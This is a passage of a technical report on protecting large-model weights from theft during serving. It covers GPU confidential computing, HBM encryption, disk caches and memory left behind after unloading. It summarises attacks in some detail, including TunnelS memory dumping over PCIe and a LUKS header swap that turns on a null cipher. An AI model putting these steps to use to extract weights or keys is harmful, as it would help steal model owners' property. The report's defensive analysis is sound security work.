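During inference, NVLink mostly carries intermediate results, but some loaders also use it to distribute weights, sending them to one GPU that forwards them to the others. On H100s, those weights would cross NVLink in plaintext, and someone with physical access to the server might be able to capture them. The owner can avoid this by loading each GPU over its own PCIe link. Hopper GPUs such as the H100 would still not meet the draft SL5 standard, which requires encryption between accelerators.

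### Whether HBM is encrypted

Two of the papers disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted after they are loaded onto the GPU. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted the entire time, including in GPU memory. Jain and colleagues say that the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) holds plaintext and that access controls limit who can read it.

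Jain and colleagues are right about Hopper and almost certainly about Blackwell. Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100, state that the GPU can process code and data only if they are in plaintext in its memory. NVIDIA's white paper describes the same arrangement for both generations, with data encrypted on the paths into and out of the GPU and decrypted on the way into protected memory. One sentence in the white paper mentions keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which may have caused some of the confusion, but the paper describes no encryption between the GPU's processor and its HBM. Asad and Grunseid don't include HBM in their list of what their system encrypts either.

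It is less clear whether Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, encrypts its HBM. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states". Access controls alone would fit that description, so it doesn't establish that the HBM is encrypted.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
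| CPU to GPU | Encrypted through a bounce buffer | Encrypted through a bounce buffer, or on the link with compatible hardware and software | Inside the protected domain |
| GPU to GPU | Plaintext | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs | Inside the protected domain, for 72 GPUs |
| HBM | Plaintext behind access controls | Almost certainly the same | Protected, by a method NVIDIA doesn't specify |

Jain and colleagues argue that encrypting HBM would slow every memory access too much. They don't measure the slowdown, but the amount of data is large. If the example model uses all its weights for each round of tokens and completes twenty rounds per second, each GPU reads 1 TB of weights per second, a hundred times the speed of the protected copy.

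The secrecy of a loaded model therefore depends on the GPU's firewall, which blocks the host from the protected region of HBM. The firewall also restricts access to the GPU's control registers, which Gu and colleagues tested by reading the H100's entire 16 MB register range from the host, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, which hides those registers from the host, but another 1,042 locations still returned values. The researchers couldn't tell what most of these locations do, because NVIDIA doesn't publish the specifications, and they asked the company to explain why the locations need to stay visible. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that confidential mode also switches off the GPU's hardware debugging port and limits the server's management controller to basic health information.

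Plaintext is harder to reach in HBM than in ordinary memory modules. HBM sits inside the GPU's package, so an attacker can't insert a cheap interposer between the memory and the processor, the way researchers did with CPU memory. They would have to open the package and probe tiny connections, with a high chance of destroying the chip. A flaw in the GPU's firmware is probably the greater danger, because an attacker who used one to get past the firewall could read the plaintext weights without a key.

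### TunnelS, CloakLM and shuffled memory

Jain and colleagues describe TunnelS, an attack on HBM that lacks such a firewall. An attacker with a modified driver can copy the memory's contents from outside the serving software. Inference leaves most of the PCIe link idle, so the attack can use the spare capacity without interrupting the model. Jain and colleagues put the time to extract 48 GB, roughly one GPU's share of the example, at about 45 seconds. They don't show the attack working on a GPU in confidential mode, whose firewall is meant to block the host from this memory.

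Their own defence, CloakLM, accepts that an attacker may get a raw copy of the memory and tries to make it hard to use. Software normally puts a model's layers in order in large, continuous blocks, so the raw copy is nearly a finished model file. CloakLM changes this in three ways:

- It loads the layers in a random order, so that traffic on the PCIe link no longer reveals which layer is which.
- It scatters the 2 MB pages that hold the weights across the GPU's memory. The GPU's own address table keeps track of them, so the model runs as before.
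- It fills the idle capacity of the PCIe link with meaningless traffic, which slows an attacker who is using that link to copy the memory.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. Over 90% of the address ranges they examined lay in continuous physical memory in an ordinary setup, compared with under 3% with CloakLM. They also took memory dumps using the TunnelS technique and tried to put the pieces back in order, checking each attempt against a known answer from the model. In about eight hours, they could rebuild up to 11 GB of a model without CloakLM, but not even 64 MB with it.

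The reason is the number of possible page orders. A 64 MB model fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways. One GPU's share of the example model would fill around 24,000 pages.

That calculation applies only to an attacker who has to guess the order of the pages. Each page is intact plaintext and holds about two million weights at one byte per weight. If patterns in the weights revealed which pages belong together, an attacker could sort them without trying every order. Jain and colleagues didn't test such an attack, and they acknowledge that determined attackers may eventually find a way around the defence.

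The evidence that shuffling protects against Hermes is weaker. Jain and colleagues had no hardware to monitor a PCIe link, so they recorded the transfers in software and simulated what an observer would see. They tested a small image-style network that sorts inputs into two classes. Shuffling its layers reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is chance level for two classes. The effect is clear, but this network is very different from a language model.

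Shuffling takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU when the model loads and has no measurable effect on the speed of answers afterward. The meaningless traffic causes a longer delay because it competes with the load, adding 9.1 seconds for the 8-billion-parameter model and 35.5 seconds for the 30-billion-parameter one. If the delay keeps growing in proportion to model size, the example model would take seven or eight minutes longer to load. In return, extracting 48 GB takes over eight minutes instead of 45 seconds, but that difference matters little to an attacker when the model stays loaded for weeks.

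CloakLM's biggest limit is that it trusts the host's operating system, the hypervisor and the drivers, and defends only against someone who reads the memory or the link from outside. Anyone who can read the GPU's address table can put the pages back in order, so CloakLM wouldn't stop the bank's administrator on an ordinary server. Confidential computing is the relevant defence against that attacker. Jain and colleagues present the two as complementary, because an attacker who got past the GPU's access controls would still have to reorder the pages. That is plausible, but they report no tests on a GPU in confidential mode. They describe their goal as making theft harder, and the shuffled weights are still unencrypted.

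## Copies on local disks

After a restart, the server has to load all 400 GB of weights into HBM again. To avoid downloading them each time, operators often keep a copy on the server's own drives. That copy remains when the power is off, so anyone who removes the drive also gets the copy.

### Why servers keep a local copy

A cold start is the process of loading a model onto a server that isn't already running it. *InstantInfer* (2026) lists four common causes: a provider with many models loads one on demand, a burst of requests requires more replicas, a developer changes the weights or settings, or a running replica crashes. Once a model is loaded, the first token of the answer to a 1,000-token prompt arrives in under a second. On a cold start, loading and setup make up more than 99% of the wait for that token.

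*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports startup times for a 16 GB model, measured after clearing any cached files from the server's memory. Startup took 201 seconds from a network file system and about 139 seconds from a local virtual disk. A dedicated flash drive would probably have been much faster. In separate read tests, the network file system delivered 34.7 MB/s and the local disk 130 MB/s. At those speeds, reading the 400 GB example would take over three hours from the network and about 51 minutes from the local disk.

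The gap can be larger with object storage. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reports that the FlashServe system started models up to 49 times faster than a loader that fetched checkpoints from S3. It was only 3.3 times faster than ServerlessLLM, which keeps checkpoints on the server, so much of the 49-fold gain probably comes from avoiding the download.

In two other studies, loading the weights took no more than about a tenth of the startup time. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026), a model with 7 billion parameters took 74.3 seconds to start from a local flash drive. Loading the weights took 6.9 seconds of that, and compiling the model's code took 24.4. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) measured vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and found that loading took 7% to 10% of the startup time. Reading the files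 from flash drives instead of memory lengthened startup by about 4%.

Those were small models on fast drives. *Tangram* (2025) reports that once engineers have sped up the other steps, loading takes the most time, and that this time grows in proportion to model size. The 7-billion-parameter model fills about 15 GB, so its drive delivered roughly 2.2 GB/s. At that rate, loading the weights alone would take three minutes in the 400 GB example. Kabakibo and colleagues used a faster array of four drives that reads 25 GB/s. It would load the same weights in 16 seconds, half the time a 100 Gb/s network connection would take.

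A local copy helps most when many servers restart together. If ten servers share one 100 Gb/s connection to object storage, they need more than five minutes to download 4 TB in total, but each can read its own drives at full speed. They can also restart while the object storage is down, as long as they can still get the decryption key.

### What each kind of cache exposes

An operator can cache the original ciphertext or the decrypted files, on either an encrypted volume or an ordinary one. (A volume is a disk, or part of one, that the operating system treats as a unit.) The table covers only what someone could learn from the disk. On an ordinary server, an administrator can also read the weights from memory.

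| Cache | Host administrator | Thief with the drive | Later tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ciphertext | File names and sizes | File names and sizes | At most the same |
| Plaintext on an encrypted volume | All the weights if the host unlocks the volume, but only ciphertext if a CVM does | Ciphertext, unless the key is on the drive too | Ciphertext, if the volume key is gone |
| Plaintext on an ordinary volume | All the weights | All the weights, unless the drive encrypts its own data | Any weights that the operator failed to erase |

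Who can read the files on an encrypted volume depends on which machine unlocks it. If the host server opens the volume, its administrator can read the files like any others. Red Hat's *New features and enhancements* describes a change to its container platform that lets a confidential container open the volume inside the TEE instead.

An owner who is free to choose should cache the original ciphertext, because caching plaintext saves very little time. Eight CPU cores can decrypt the 400 GB checkpoint in about 3.6 seconds, and plaintext cached on an encrypted volume still has to be decrypted on every read. The original ciphertext also keeps its authentication tags and signed manifest, so the loader can detect a changed file.

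Software often makes that choice harder. By default, vLLM memory-maps weights from safetensors files, so the files must be readable at some path. An owner who decrypts the checkpoint with a separate program has to put the plaintext files where vLLM can read them. An in-memory file system keeps them off the disk but needs another 400 GB of RAM. The alternative is a loader that decrypts the weights as it streams them to the accelerators.

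### Disk encryption without tamper detection

Linux encrypts volumes with dm-crypt, a part of the kernel that encrypts data on its way to the disk and decrypts it on the way back. LUKS is the usual format for storing the settings and keys. According to Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026), the default cipher is AES-XTS on sectors of 512 bytes. XTS encrypts each 16-byte block P_j of a sector using two keys:

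T_j = AES_K2(s) · α^j

C_j = AES_K1(P_j ⊕ T_j) ⊕ T_j

Here s is the sector's number, j is the block's position in the sector, and α is a fixed element of a finite field. T_j changes with location, so identical blocks in different places encrypt to different ciphertext. The server can also read or change any sector without processing the rest of the disk.

XTS has no authentication tag, because a 512-byte sector of plaintext has to fit into a 512-byte sector on the disk. If a malicious host changes one 16-byte block of ciphertext, that block decrypts to random bytes and the server gets no error. In the example model, this would scramble 16 weights. The host can't choose their new values, but it can damage the model or crash the server.

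XTS is deterministic, like the memory encryption in server CPUs, so a host that records the disk repeatedly can also see which blocks have changed and restore any of them to an earlier version. Red Hat knows of no good defence against this for writable disks in Linux.

Linux can store authentication tags separately with a component called dm-integrity. But *Full disk encryption for confidential computing guests in the cloud* (Sinha, 2026), a talk by a Red Hat engineer, described authenticated disk encryption in LUKS as still experimental in June 2026. Authenticated encryption needs extra space and slows the disk. It also doesn't prevent rollback, because the host can restore an old block together with its old tag.

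Weights are easier to protect because they don't change after the owner publishes them. For read-only data, Sinha recommends dm-verity, which hashes every block, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on up to a single root hash. The kernel checks each block against this tree when reading it. For the example model, with 4 KiB blocks, the tree takes up about 3.1 GB, but the server needs only the 32-byte root in advance. If the root is part of the machine's measurements, the host can't substitute an older model, which would have a different root. dm-verity doesn't keep the weights secret, so the owner also has to encrypt them.

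### Where the volume key lives

LUKS uses a form of envelope encryption. A random volume key encrypts the data, and a keyslot in the header at the start of the disk holds a copy of that key, encrypted under a passphrase or another secret. While the volume is open, the kernel also keeps the volume key in memory, where an ordinary server's administrator can read it but a CVM's host cannot.

The header is a weak point because LUKS doesn't authenticate it. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes an attack that affected eight confidential computing systems:

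1. The attacker, who controls the disk, copies the header of a volume that the CVM's passphrase can open.
2. The attacker leaves the keyslot alone but changes the cipher for the data to "cipher_null", an option that returns data unencrypted.
3. The CVM opens the keyslot with its passphrase, sees no error and starts using the volume.
4. The CVM writes its secrets to the disk, and the attacker reads them.

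If those secrets included a plaintext cache of the model, the attacker would get all 400 GB without breaking any encryption. In older versions of the LUKS tools, the attacker could apply the null cipher to the keyslot too, and then any passphrase would open it. Version 2.8.1 blocks the null cipher for the keyslot but still allows it for the data.

By the end of October 2025, seven of the eight projects had released fixes, and the eighth, Confidential Containers, said it did not use the affected code in production. Trail of Bits found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. It recommends copying the header into protected memory, checking its authentication code there, and opening the volume with that copy. If the CVM checked the header on the disk instead, the host could swap it after the check but before the CVM used it. Owners also have to remove the unpatched images from their release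 policies.

### Opening the volume after a reboot

The simplest policy is never to reopen the encrypted disk after a reboot. Anjuna's vendor documentation, *Security overview of an AMD SEV Confidential VM’s ephemeral disk*, describes a design that keeps the disk key only in the confidential VM's memory. A reboot destroys the key and makes the disk unreadable, even to the same VM. This is very safe, but the server then has to download the model again, which gives up the main benefit of the cache.

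A CVM can instead seal the volume key to its virtual TPM, which releases the key only if the boot measurements match. Red Hat points out that every machine started from the same public image can have the same measurements. An attacker who controls the host can therefore attach the victim's virtual TPM to a new system disk with the same image and the attacker's own login. The measurements still match, so the TPM releases the key. To prevent this, the owner has to tie the key to an early stage of startup, when nobody can log in, and then change the measurements before logins become possible.

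In attested release, a key broker outside the machine controls the release of the key. *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs*, a talk at the Linux conference All Systems Go!, proposes that a confidential VM encrypt its disk on first boot with a random key stored in the broker. After each reboot, the VM attests again, and the broker returns the same key if it accepts the evidence. The presenters were still submitting the necessary changes to Trustee and the Linux startup tools.

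The broker should hold a separate key for each volume, because a key shared by every copy of an image would open all their disks. The broker also needs to know which program is requesting the key. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that when several containers share one CVM, they all have the same boot measurements, so any of them could request the key to the weights. The company's system adds an identity for each container, so a container with a different image or different startup arguments gets the encrypted volume but not the key.

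### Copies that nobody planned

An owner can choose a safe cache and still leave plaintext elsewhere on the disk. When vLLM downloads a model by name from Hugging Face, the main public library of models, it stores the files by default in a cache folder in the home directory of the account running it, and they stay there after vLLM stops. If the repository holds a private checkpoint in plaintext, the download leaves a plaintext copy in that folder.

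vLLM also saves the code it compiles for a model, so that the next start is faster. Kabakibo and colleagues report that this step takes 3 to 6 seconds with the saved files and 11 to 21 without them. The files for the models they tested were at most about 1.7 MB, far too small to contain the weights, but they may reveal something about the architecture.

Converted weights are a greater risk. An engineer may quantise the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, and save the result as new files. A four-bit version of the example model adds 200 GB of plaintext to the disk unless the engineer encrypts it separately.

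Kata Containers' *Kata guest image management design* explains that ordinary container software downloads an image's layers into storage on the host and unpacks them there. If an unencrypted image contains the weights, this leaves a readable copy on the host before the model starts.

Confidential Containers is an open-source project that runs containers inside CVMs. According to Arm's *Confidential Containers*, software inside the CVM, rather than the host, downloads and unpacks the image. But an undated entry in Red Hat's issue tracker reports that the host's container software also downloaded the image, though nothing used that copy. This is harmless if the image is encrypted, but if the owner only signed it, the host has a readable copy of the weights.

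A 400 GB model may not fit in the CVM's memory alongside everything else, so the host can supply a scratch disk that the CVM encrypts and formats, according to slides from FOSDEM, a software conference. *Secure mount with Block Device*, the project's guide, says that the software generates a random throwaway key if the owner doesn't specify one, which is a good default. But tamper detection is off by default because it slows the disk by more than 30%. The owner can have the key broker supply the key for storage that has to survive a restart.

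Red Hat warns that the default policy in its version lets a cluster administrator run commands inside a confidential container. The administrator could use such a command to read the files on an encrypted volume while it is open. Red Hat tells customers to disable at least this function before using the system in production.

The operating system can also write memory to disk by itself, moving data to a swap area when memory runs short. That data may include a loader's plaintext buffers or files from a file system held in memory. A CVM's memory encryption doesn't protect swapped data, because the CPU decrypts the data before the kernel writes it to the virtual disk. Disabling swap is safest. If the server needs swap, the owner can encrypt the swap area under a new random key at each boot.

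A crash dump of the loader also writes the data key and some weights to the disk. NVIDIA's CUDA software can dump a GPU's memory after an error too, but only if someone enables this. If the approved image must keep these functions, the owner should send the dumps to a volume encrypted with a throwaway key.

A hypervisor can take a snapshot of a virtual machine's disk, and often its memory, at any moment, and the snapshot preserves files that someone later deletes. A memory snapshot of an ordinary virtual machine may include the data key and the key to every open volume. With a CVM, the host can save only ciphertext if the CVM encrypts everything it writes to disk.

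NVIDIA's design lets a CVM write weights to encrypted storage only if the policy permits it. The CVM can also keep temporary readable files inside it until a cleanup at shutdown, but an operator can cut the power before the cleanup runs. Encrypting these files with a throwaway key protects against this because the key disappears without a cleanup.

### Why deleting a file isn't enough

Deleting a file normally removes its entry from the file system and marks its space as free. The data stays on the disk until new data overwrites it, and recovery software can often find it.

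Overwriting a file on a flash drive doesn't reliably remove the old data. The drive has to erase a large block of memory cells before it can write to any of them again, so it writes the new data to a different location and updates its internal map. The old data remains until the drive erases its block, which may be much later. Until then, the server can't reach it, but someone who takes the drive apart and reads the chips may be able to.

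Drives also contain spare flash that the server can't address. A 4 TB drive with 7% extra would have 280 GB of it, which is more than the size of the model's four-bit version.

### Overwriting, sanitising and destroying the key

The current US guidance is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), or NIST SP 800-88 Revision 2, which replaced the 2014 version. NIST's July 2025 draft defines sanitisation as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data. Cyber Compliance Watch's *NIST SP 800-88* summarises the three levels of sanitisation: Clear overwrites the storage a user can reach, Purge is meant to defeat laboratory recovery, and Destroy means shredding or burning the drive.

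| Method | Level | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the file | None | The file system's record of it | All the data |
| Overwriting | Clear | Data at addresses the server can write to | Old copies in other parts of the flash |
| The drive's own sanitise command | Purge | Data on the whole drive, including spare flash | Data that faulty firmware misses |
| Cryptographic erasure | Purge | Access to everything encrypted under the key | Everything, if one copy of the key survives |
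| Shredding or burning | Destroy | The drive | Snapshots and backups elsewhere |

A sanitise command erases the whole drive, so an operator can't use it to remove just one customer's model from a shared drive. Cryptographic erasure can instantly remove a single volume, and it also makes any snapshots of that volume's ciphertext unreadable.

Revision 2 focuses most on cryptographic erasure. According to NIST (2025), the revision replaced the details of other techniques with recommendations to follow IEEE 2883, an industry standard, or specifications from the NSA or the organisation itself. It also added guidance on which keys are suitable for cryptographic erasure, how to wipe them, and when keys managed outside the device are "potentially acceptable". The guidance on external keys is relevant to a volume key in a KMS or key broker, because the service may have backups that the owner can't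 see.

AWS uses this method for the flash drives inside its servers. AWS says in its documentation that a hardware module encrypts these drives with XTS-AES-256, using a separate key for each customer and volume. The keys never leave the module, AWS staff can't access them, and the module destroys them when the customer stops or terminates the machine. The customer can't turn this encryption off. Even a plaintext cache should therefore be unreadable to a later tenant or to a thief who takes only the drive.

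This encryption offers no protection from someone who has taken over the running machine, because the hardware decrypts the files for any program allowed to read them. With network disks, by contrast, Amazon's own card in the server encrypts the data before sending it over the network, according to AWS's *Putting the pieces together*. In both cases, the data reaches Amazon's hardware in whatever form the customer's software wrote it, so an owner who doesn't want to rely on Amazon's promise has to encrypt the volume inside the CVM first.

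Cryptographic erasure fails if plaintext reached the drive before encryption was turned on, or if a copy of the key survives. LUKS makes the key harder to recover by spreading each keyslot over 4,000 stripes, all of which are needed to rebuild it. But a flash drive may keep old copies of every stripe after the owner overwrites them, and anyone with those copies and the passphrase could open the volume. A key that was held only in a CVM's memory leaves no such copies on the drive.

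If a server caches the original ciphertext, the owner can't make that copy unreadable by destroying the model's data key, because other servers still need the key. If the key later leaks, anyone with the key and the old drive can decrypt the cached files. To prevent this, the owner can put the ciphertext on a volume encrypted with its own temporary key, which is lost on reboot. This adds a second round of decryption, and the server has to download the files again after each reboot. If the cache has to survive reboots, the key broker can hold the volume key and delete it when the server is retired.

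## Copies left in memory after a model is unloaded

Memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but a server often runs for months after it stops serving a particular model. "Unloading" can mean any of four events, and how much of the model stays readable while the server keeps running depends on which one the operator carried out.

| Event | What can stay in host memory | What can stay in HBM |
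|---|---|---|
| A program frees the model's tensors but keeps running | Old buffers, keys and the page cache | The weights, until the program reuses the space |
| A program puts the model to sleep | All the weights or a small part of the model, depending on the setting | Released memory that the driver may not have cleared yet |
| The program exits or crashes | The page cache, and released memory that nothing has overwritten | Released memory, or the whole model if another process still holds it |
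| The operator ends the virtual machine and resets the accelerators | Only ciphertext, if the machine was a CVM | Nothing, if the reset clears the memory |

### Why freed memory keeps its contents

Freeing memory, like deleting a file, only marks the space as available. The software leaves the contents in place because erasing them takes time and the next program to use the space will overwrite them anyway.

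Programs also avoid returning memory to the system, since allocating it again is slow. PyTorch, the library under most serving software, keeps freed HBM in a pool. If a program deletes a 256 MiB table of weights, the block goes back to the pool and the weights stay in it until PyTorch gives the block to another tensor. PyTorch pools pinned host memory too, so a loader that staged the model through eight 64 MiB buffers can leave 512 MiB of plaintext in host memory for as long as the program runs.

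In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) measured this effect with users' prompts. They ran models with llama.cpp, a program popular on personal computers. They put a random identifier into each prompt and searched the program's memory afterward. Each answer left 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt. After twelve users had taken turns, the researchers could still recover prompts from eleven of them.

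The copies came from ordinary operations. When a text string outgrows its buffer, the program moves it to a larger one and leaves the old contents behind. Parsing a request also creates temporary objects that the program soon frees. Ibrahim and colleagues changed the program to wipe some of these buffers. This reduced the number of copies from 110 to 78, but they could still recover prompts from eleven of the twelve users. The difficulty was finding every copy rather than keeping the program fast, as wiping one large structure changed response times by less than 0.6%.

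Weights are easier to find in memory than prompts because a loader handles weights in a few large buffers. A data key is harder to find, much like a prompt, because it is short and arrives in a message that software has to parse.

After stopping the program, Ibrahim and colleagues found no remaining copies in the memory they could search, but they caution that this doesn't prove physical erasure. Linux clears a page before giving it to another ordinary program, so that program can't read the old contents. Until Linux clears the page, whoever runs the hypervisor may still find them. *VM Memory Zeroing and Wipe on Shutdown*, from the documentation for the security-focused system Ghaf, describes a kernel setting that wipes pages as soon as a program releases them. This is better for weights and keys than a separate setting that wipes pages only before their next use.

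### The page cache

Linux keeps the contents of recently read files in spare memory. This page cache belongs to the kernel, so it remains after the serving program exits and even after the operator deletes the program's container. On a server with 2 TB of memory, a 400 GB model may stay cached for weeks because the kernel doesn't need the space for anything else.

If the loader reads the owner's original ciphertext from disk, the kernel's page cache holds only ciphertext. But if the operator keeps plaintext files on an encrypted volume, the kernel decrypts them before caching them, and the whole model can stay in memory in readable form. vLLM memory-maps weight files by default, which uses this cache. Decrypted weights written to an in-memory file system also stay in memory until someone deletes them.

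An administrator can tell Linux to drop the page cache, but the released pages keep their contents until the kernel wipes or reuses them. A loader can avoid making a copy in the page cache by reading files with direct I/O, which bypasses the cache.

### vLLM's sleep mode

Some operators leave weights in host memory on purpose. vLLM (2025) introduced sleep mode for people with two models that fit on a GPU separately but not together. Reloading a model at every switch took 30 to more than 100 seconds, and waking one from sleep was 18 to 200 times faster.

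According to vLLM's current *Sleep Mode* documentation, level 1 copies the weights to host memory and level 2 discards them. Both levels also discard the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for requests in progress. Level 0 only pauses the model and leaves the weights in HBM.

Level 1 leaves all 400 GB of the example model in host memory. In a CVM, the eight GPUs can send back their 50 GB shares in about five seconds if they all reach the 10.7 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured on one GPU. Waking the model takes about as long. Neither step needs the data key, so the model can still be woken after its owner revokes the key.

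The log in imokuri's *vLLM Sleep Mode* (2025), a personal blog post, shows this on a smaller scale. Putting the model to sleep freed 83.04 GiB on a GPU, of which vLLM copied 75.16 GiB to host memory and discarded the rest. The first sleep took about 42 seconds and later ones were much faster, probably because PyTorch had kept the pinned buffers from the first. If so, the host may hold a complete copy of the weights even after the model wakes up.

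On an ordinary server, the administrator could already read the HBM, but now a snapshot of the host's memory also contains the entire model. In a CVM, the copy is in private memory that the host can't read. However, the weights have still moved from HBM, which is very hard to tap, to ordinary memory modules, where researchers have attached cheap interposers. The weights also pass through those modules during loading, but only for seconds, whereas a sleeping model can stay there for days. A provider that doesn't trust the bank with physical access should therefore disable level 1. An owner who decrypts the weights only inside the accelerator must also disable it, because level 1 would create the host copy that the design is meant to prevent.

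Level 2 leaves much less in host memory. vLLM releases the weights and must load them again on waking, which takes about 32 seconds for the example over a 100 Gb/s network. But it still backs up everything else that the model allocated while loading. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on four GPUs, it frees 80 GiB per GPU and keeps 2.35 GiB per GPU in host memory. At the same amount per GPU, eight GPUs would leave about 19 GiB.

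Most of this data isn't weights, but some can be. Tensors computed from the weights keep their old values, and if one block of memory mixes weights with other data, vLLM backs up the whole block. Users can also list weights that level 2 should preserve. The documentation describes the contents of the discarded weights as "undefined" after waking, which doesn't mean that vLLM has erased them.

The commands for sleeping and waking are available over the network only in vLLM's development mode, and vLLM warns against exposing them to users. Anyone who could reach them on a confidential server could make the server copy the weights out of HBM. If an owner doesn't need sleep mode, the approved image should leave it off.

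### Weights that outlive the program

When a program exits, the GPU driver normally releases all of the program's HBM, including the memory that held the weights. The same happens after a crash, but a crash skips any code in the program that would have wiped keys or buffers first, so a safe design can't depend on that code.

NVIDIA's *Restore LLM Inference Capacity in Seconds with Shadow Engine Recovery* describes a system designed to keep weights in GPU memory after the program serving the model fails. A separate process, the GPU Memory Service, owns the weights, and the serving program only attaches to them. The GPU keeps the memory allocated as long as any process holds a reference to it. A second copy of the serving program, already started but idle, waits on the same GPUs and takes over if the active one fails.

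NVIDIA tested this with two servers, each running GLM-5.2 split across eight GPUs, by killing one of the serving programs. The standby began answering requests after 7.3 seconds, compared with 283 seconds for a full restart. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) uses the same approach to preserve memory after GPU errors, with the standby process itself holding the reference.

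This matters for secrecy because all 400 GB stay in HBM even after an operator kills the serving program, and a standby may start serving the model again within seconds. To remove the weights, the operator must also stop the standby and the memory service. NVIDIA's *Shadow Engine Failover* calls the feature experimental and says the weights are lost if the memory service, the GPU or the server fails.

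Memory can also stay allocated by mistake. NVIDIA's DGX Spark is a small computer whose CPU and GPU share memory. In *Driver 590.48.01 regression*, a DGX Spark user reports that about 80 GB remained in use after a program exited cleanly. Dropping the page cache, unloading the driver or rebooting released the memory. The report doesn't show that anyone could read the old contents, but the failure is a good reason to check that memory is free after stopping a model.

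### What clears HBM between programs

Public evidence is thin on whether a GPU clears HBM before another program gets it. A reply in the OpenCV forum thread *When i release the gpumat from bufferPoll,but data is still in memory* points out that, according to CUDA's documentation, newly allocated memory "is not cleared". Another user, in the NVIDIA forum thread *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, believes that newer versions of CUDA scrub freed memory before its next use. A third user complains that NVIDIA hid this information in a slide deck.

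Both statements could be true, because NVIDIA may clear memory between programs without guaranteeing that newly allocated memory contains zeros. But an owner can't rely on undocumented behavior, and clearing can fail. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36353* (2025), an entry in a vulnerability database run by Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes GPUs that didn't adequately clear their global memory, where the weights are stored. A malicious program on the same GPU could read leftover values. The entry rates the flaw as medium, at 6.5 out of 10.

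The best-known leak of this kind came from local memory, a small, fast area that GPU programs use for intermediate results. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), first published on Trail of Bits' blog, showed that some AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination GPUs left data there. On one AMD card, an attacker could read about 5.5 MB each time the GPU ran a program, or 181 MB per question to a model with 7 billion parameters. This was enough to reconstruct the model's answer, but the attack didn't read stored weights.

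The safest course is for the serving program to overwrite the weights itself before freeing the memory. An H100 can write about 3 TB per second to its HBM, so overwriting a 50 GB share of the weights takes around 0.02 seconds.

### Clearing a machine for the next customer

A cloud company that reassigns a server has to clear both the server's main memory and the GPU's HBM. AWS's *Isolation on Physical Hosts*, written for a service that streams applications to users, says the hypervisor sets a stopped virtual machine's memory to zero before allocating that memory to a new machine. This covers the memory the hypervisor manages. For HBM, the provider has to reset the GPU, and a model owner should ask what that reset clears.

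A GPU in confidential mode holds plaintext in its HBM, so destroying a key can't make the contents unreadable, and the hardware has to wipe them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* assumes that a hostile operator can detach a GPU from one virtual machine and attach it to another. Based on NVIDIA's patents, it explains that the GPU's security processor deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access that memory again.

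The driver can also erase memory while the GPU is running by sending the security processor signed commands to overwrite freed pages. Because the commands are signed, the host can't change what they erase. However, the completion signal is unprotected, so a hostile host might report that the erasure is finished before it is. The firewall would still keep the host out of the protected region, so the greater risk is probably that one program in the CVM could read data left behind by another.

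Stopping the serving program doesn't trigger the full wipe. An H100 in confidential mode must be reset before it can open a new encrypted session with the driver, so operators keep the driver loaded between programs. The session and its keys therefore remain after the model is unloaded. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs could leave a confidential GPU in an unclear state, where it appeared fully busy but ran slowly. They rebooted between tests to get accurate timings, but rebooting is also good practice for secrecy.

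### What happens to a CVM's memory key

A CVM's private memory is easier to erase than HBM. The CPU encrypts it with a temporary key that only this CVM uses, and discards the key when the CVM ends. The memory modules may still contain 400 GB of encrypted weights from a sleeping model, but the weights can't be decrypted without the key. This cryptographic erasure also covers forgotten buffers, the guest's page cache and stray copies of the data key.

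When virtual machines share a memory encryption key, ending one of them doesn't make its leftover data unreadable. AWS's *Data protection* says that servers with Amazon's Graviton2 and later processors destroy their memory keys when the host reboots or powers down. Ending one customer's virtual machine doesn't reboot or power down the host, so the hypervisor still has to clear the memory. On machines with AMD's SEV-SNP, AWS uses a separate key for each instance.

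The protection begins only when the CVM shuts down. If the owner's software stops one model and loads another in the same CVM, the memory key stays in use and the leftover copies of the first model's weights stay in memory. A hostile host can also pause the CVM and claim to have shut it down. The host can't read the paused memory, but it can keep it until someone discovers a flaw that makes it readable.

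### A leftover key matters as much as leftover weights

An attacker who finds one forgotten 64 MiB buffer of plaintext gets about 0.017% of the example model. If they instead find the 32-byte data key and have the ciphertext, they can read the whole model.

The data key is also likely to exist in several places, including the cryptographic library's expanded copy and the buffers that handled the key broker's reply. The temporary private key and the broker's session token are nearly as sensitive, because either may let an attacker obtain the data key.

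A compiler may remove code that overwrites these secrets if the program never reads that memory again, so programmers use special wiping functions that the compiler has to keep. In languages such as Python, the runtime may also have copied the key to places the programmer can't reach.

A simpler solution is to hold the keys in a small separate program that decrypts the chunks into memory shared with the serving program, then exits as soon as the model is loaded. If the kernel wipes released pages, exiting clears every copy of the keys from the program's own memory, including copies the programmer didn't know about. When a model wakes from level 2 sleep, the CVM should attest again to get the keys, even though keeping them in memory would be quicker.

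### A safe order for shutting down

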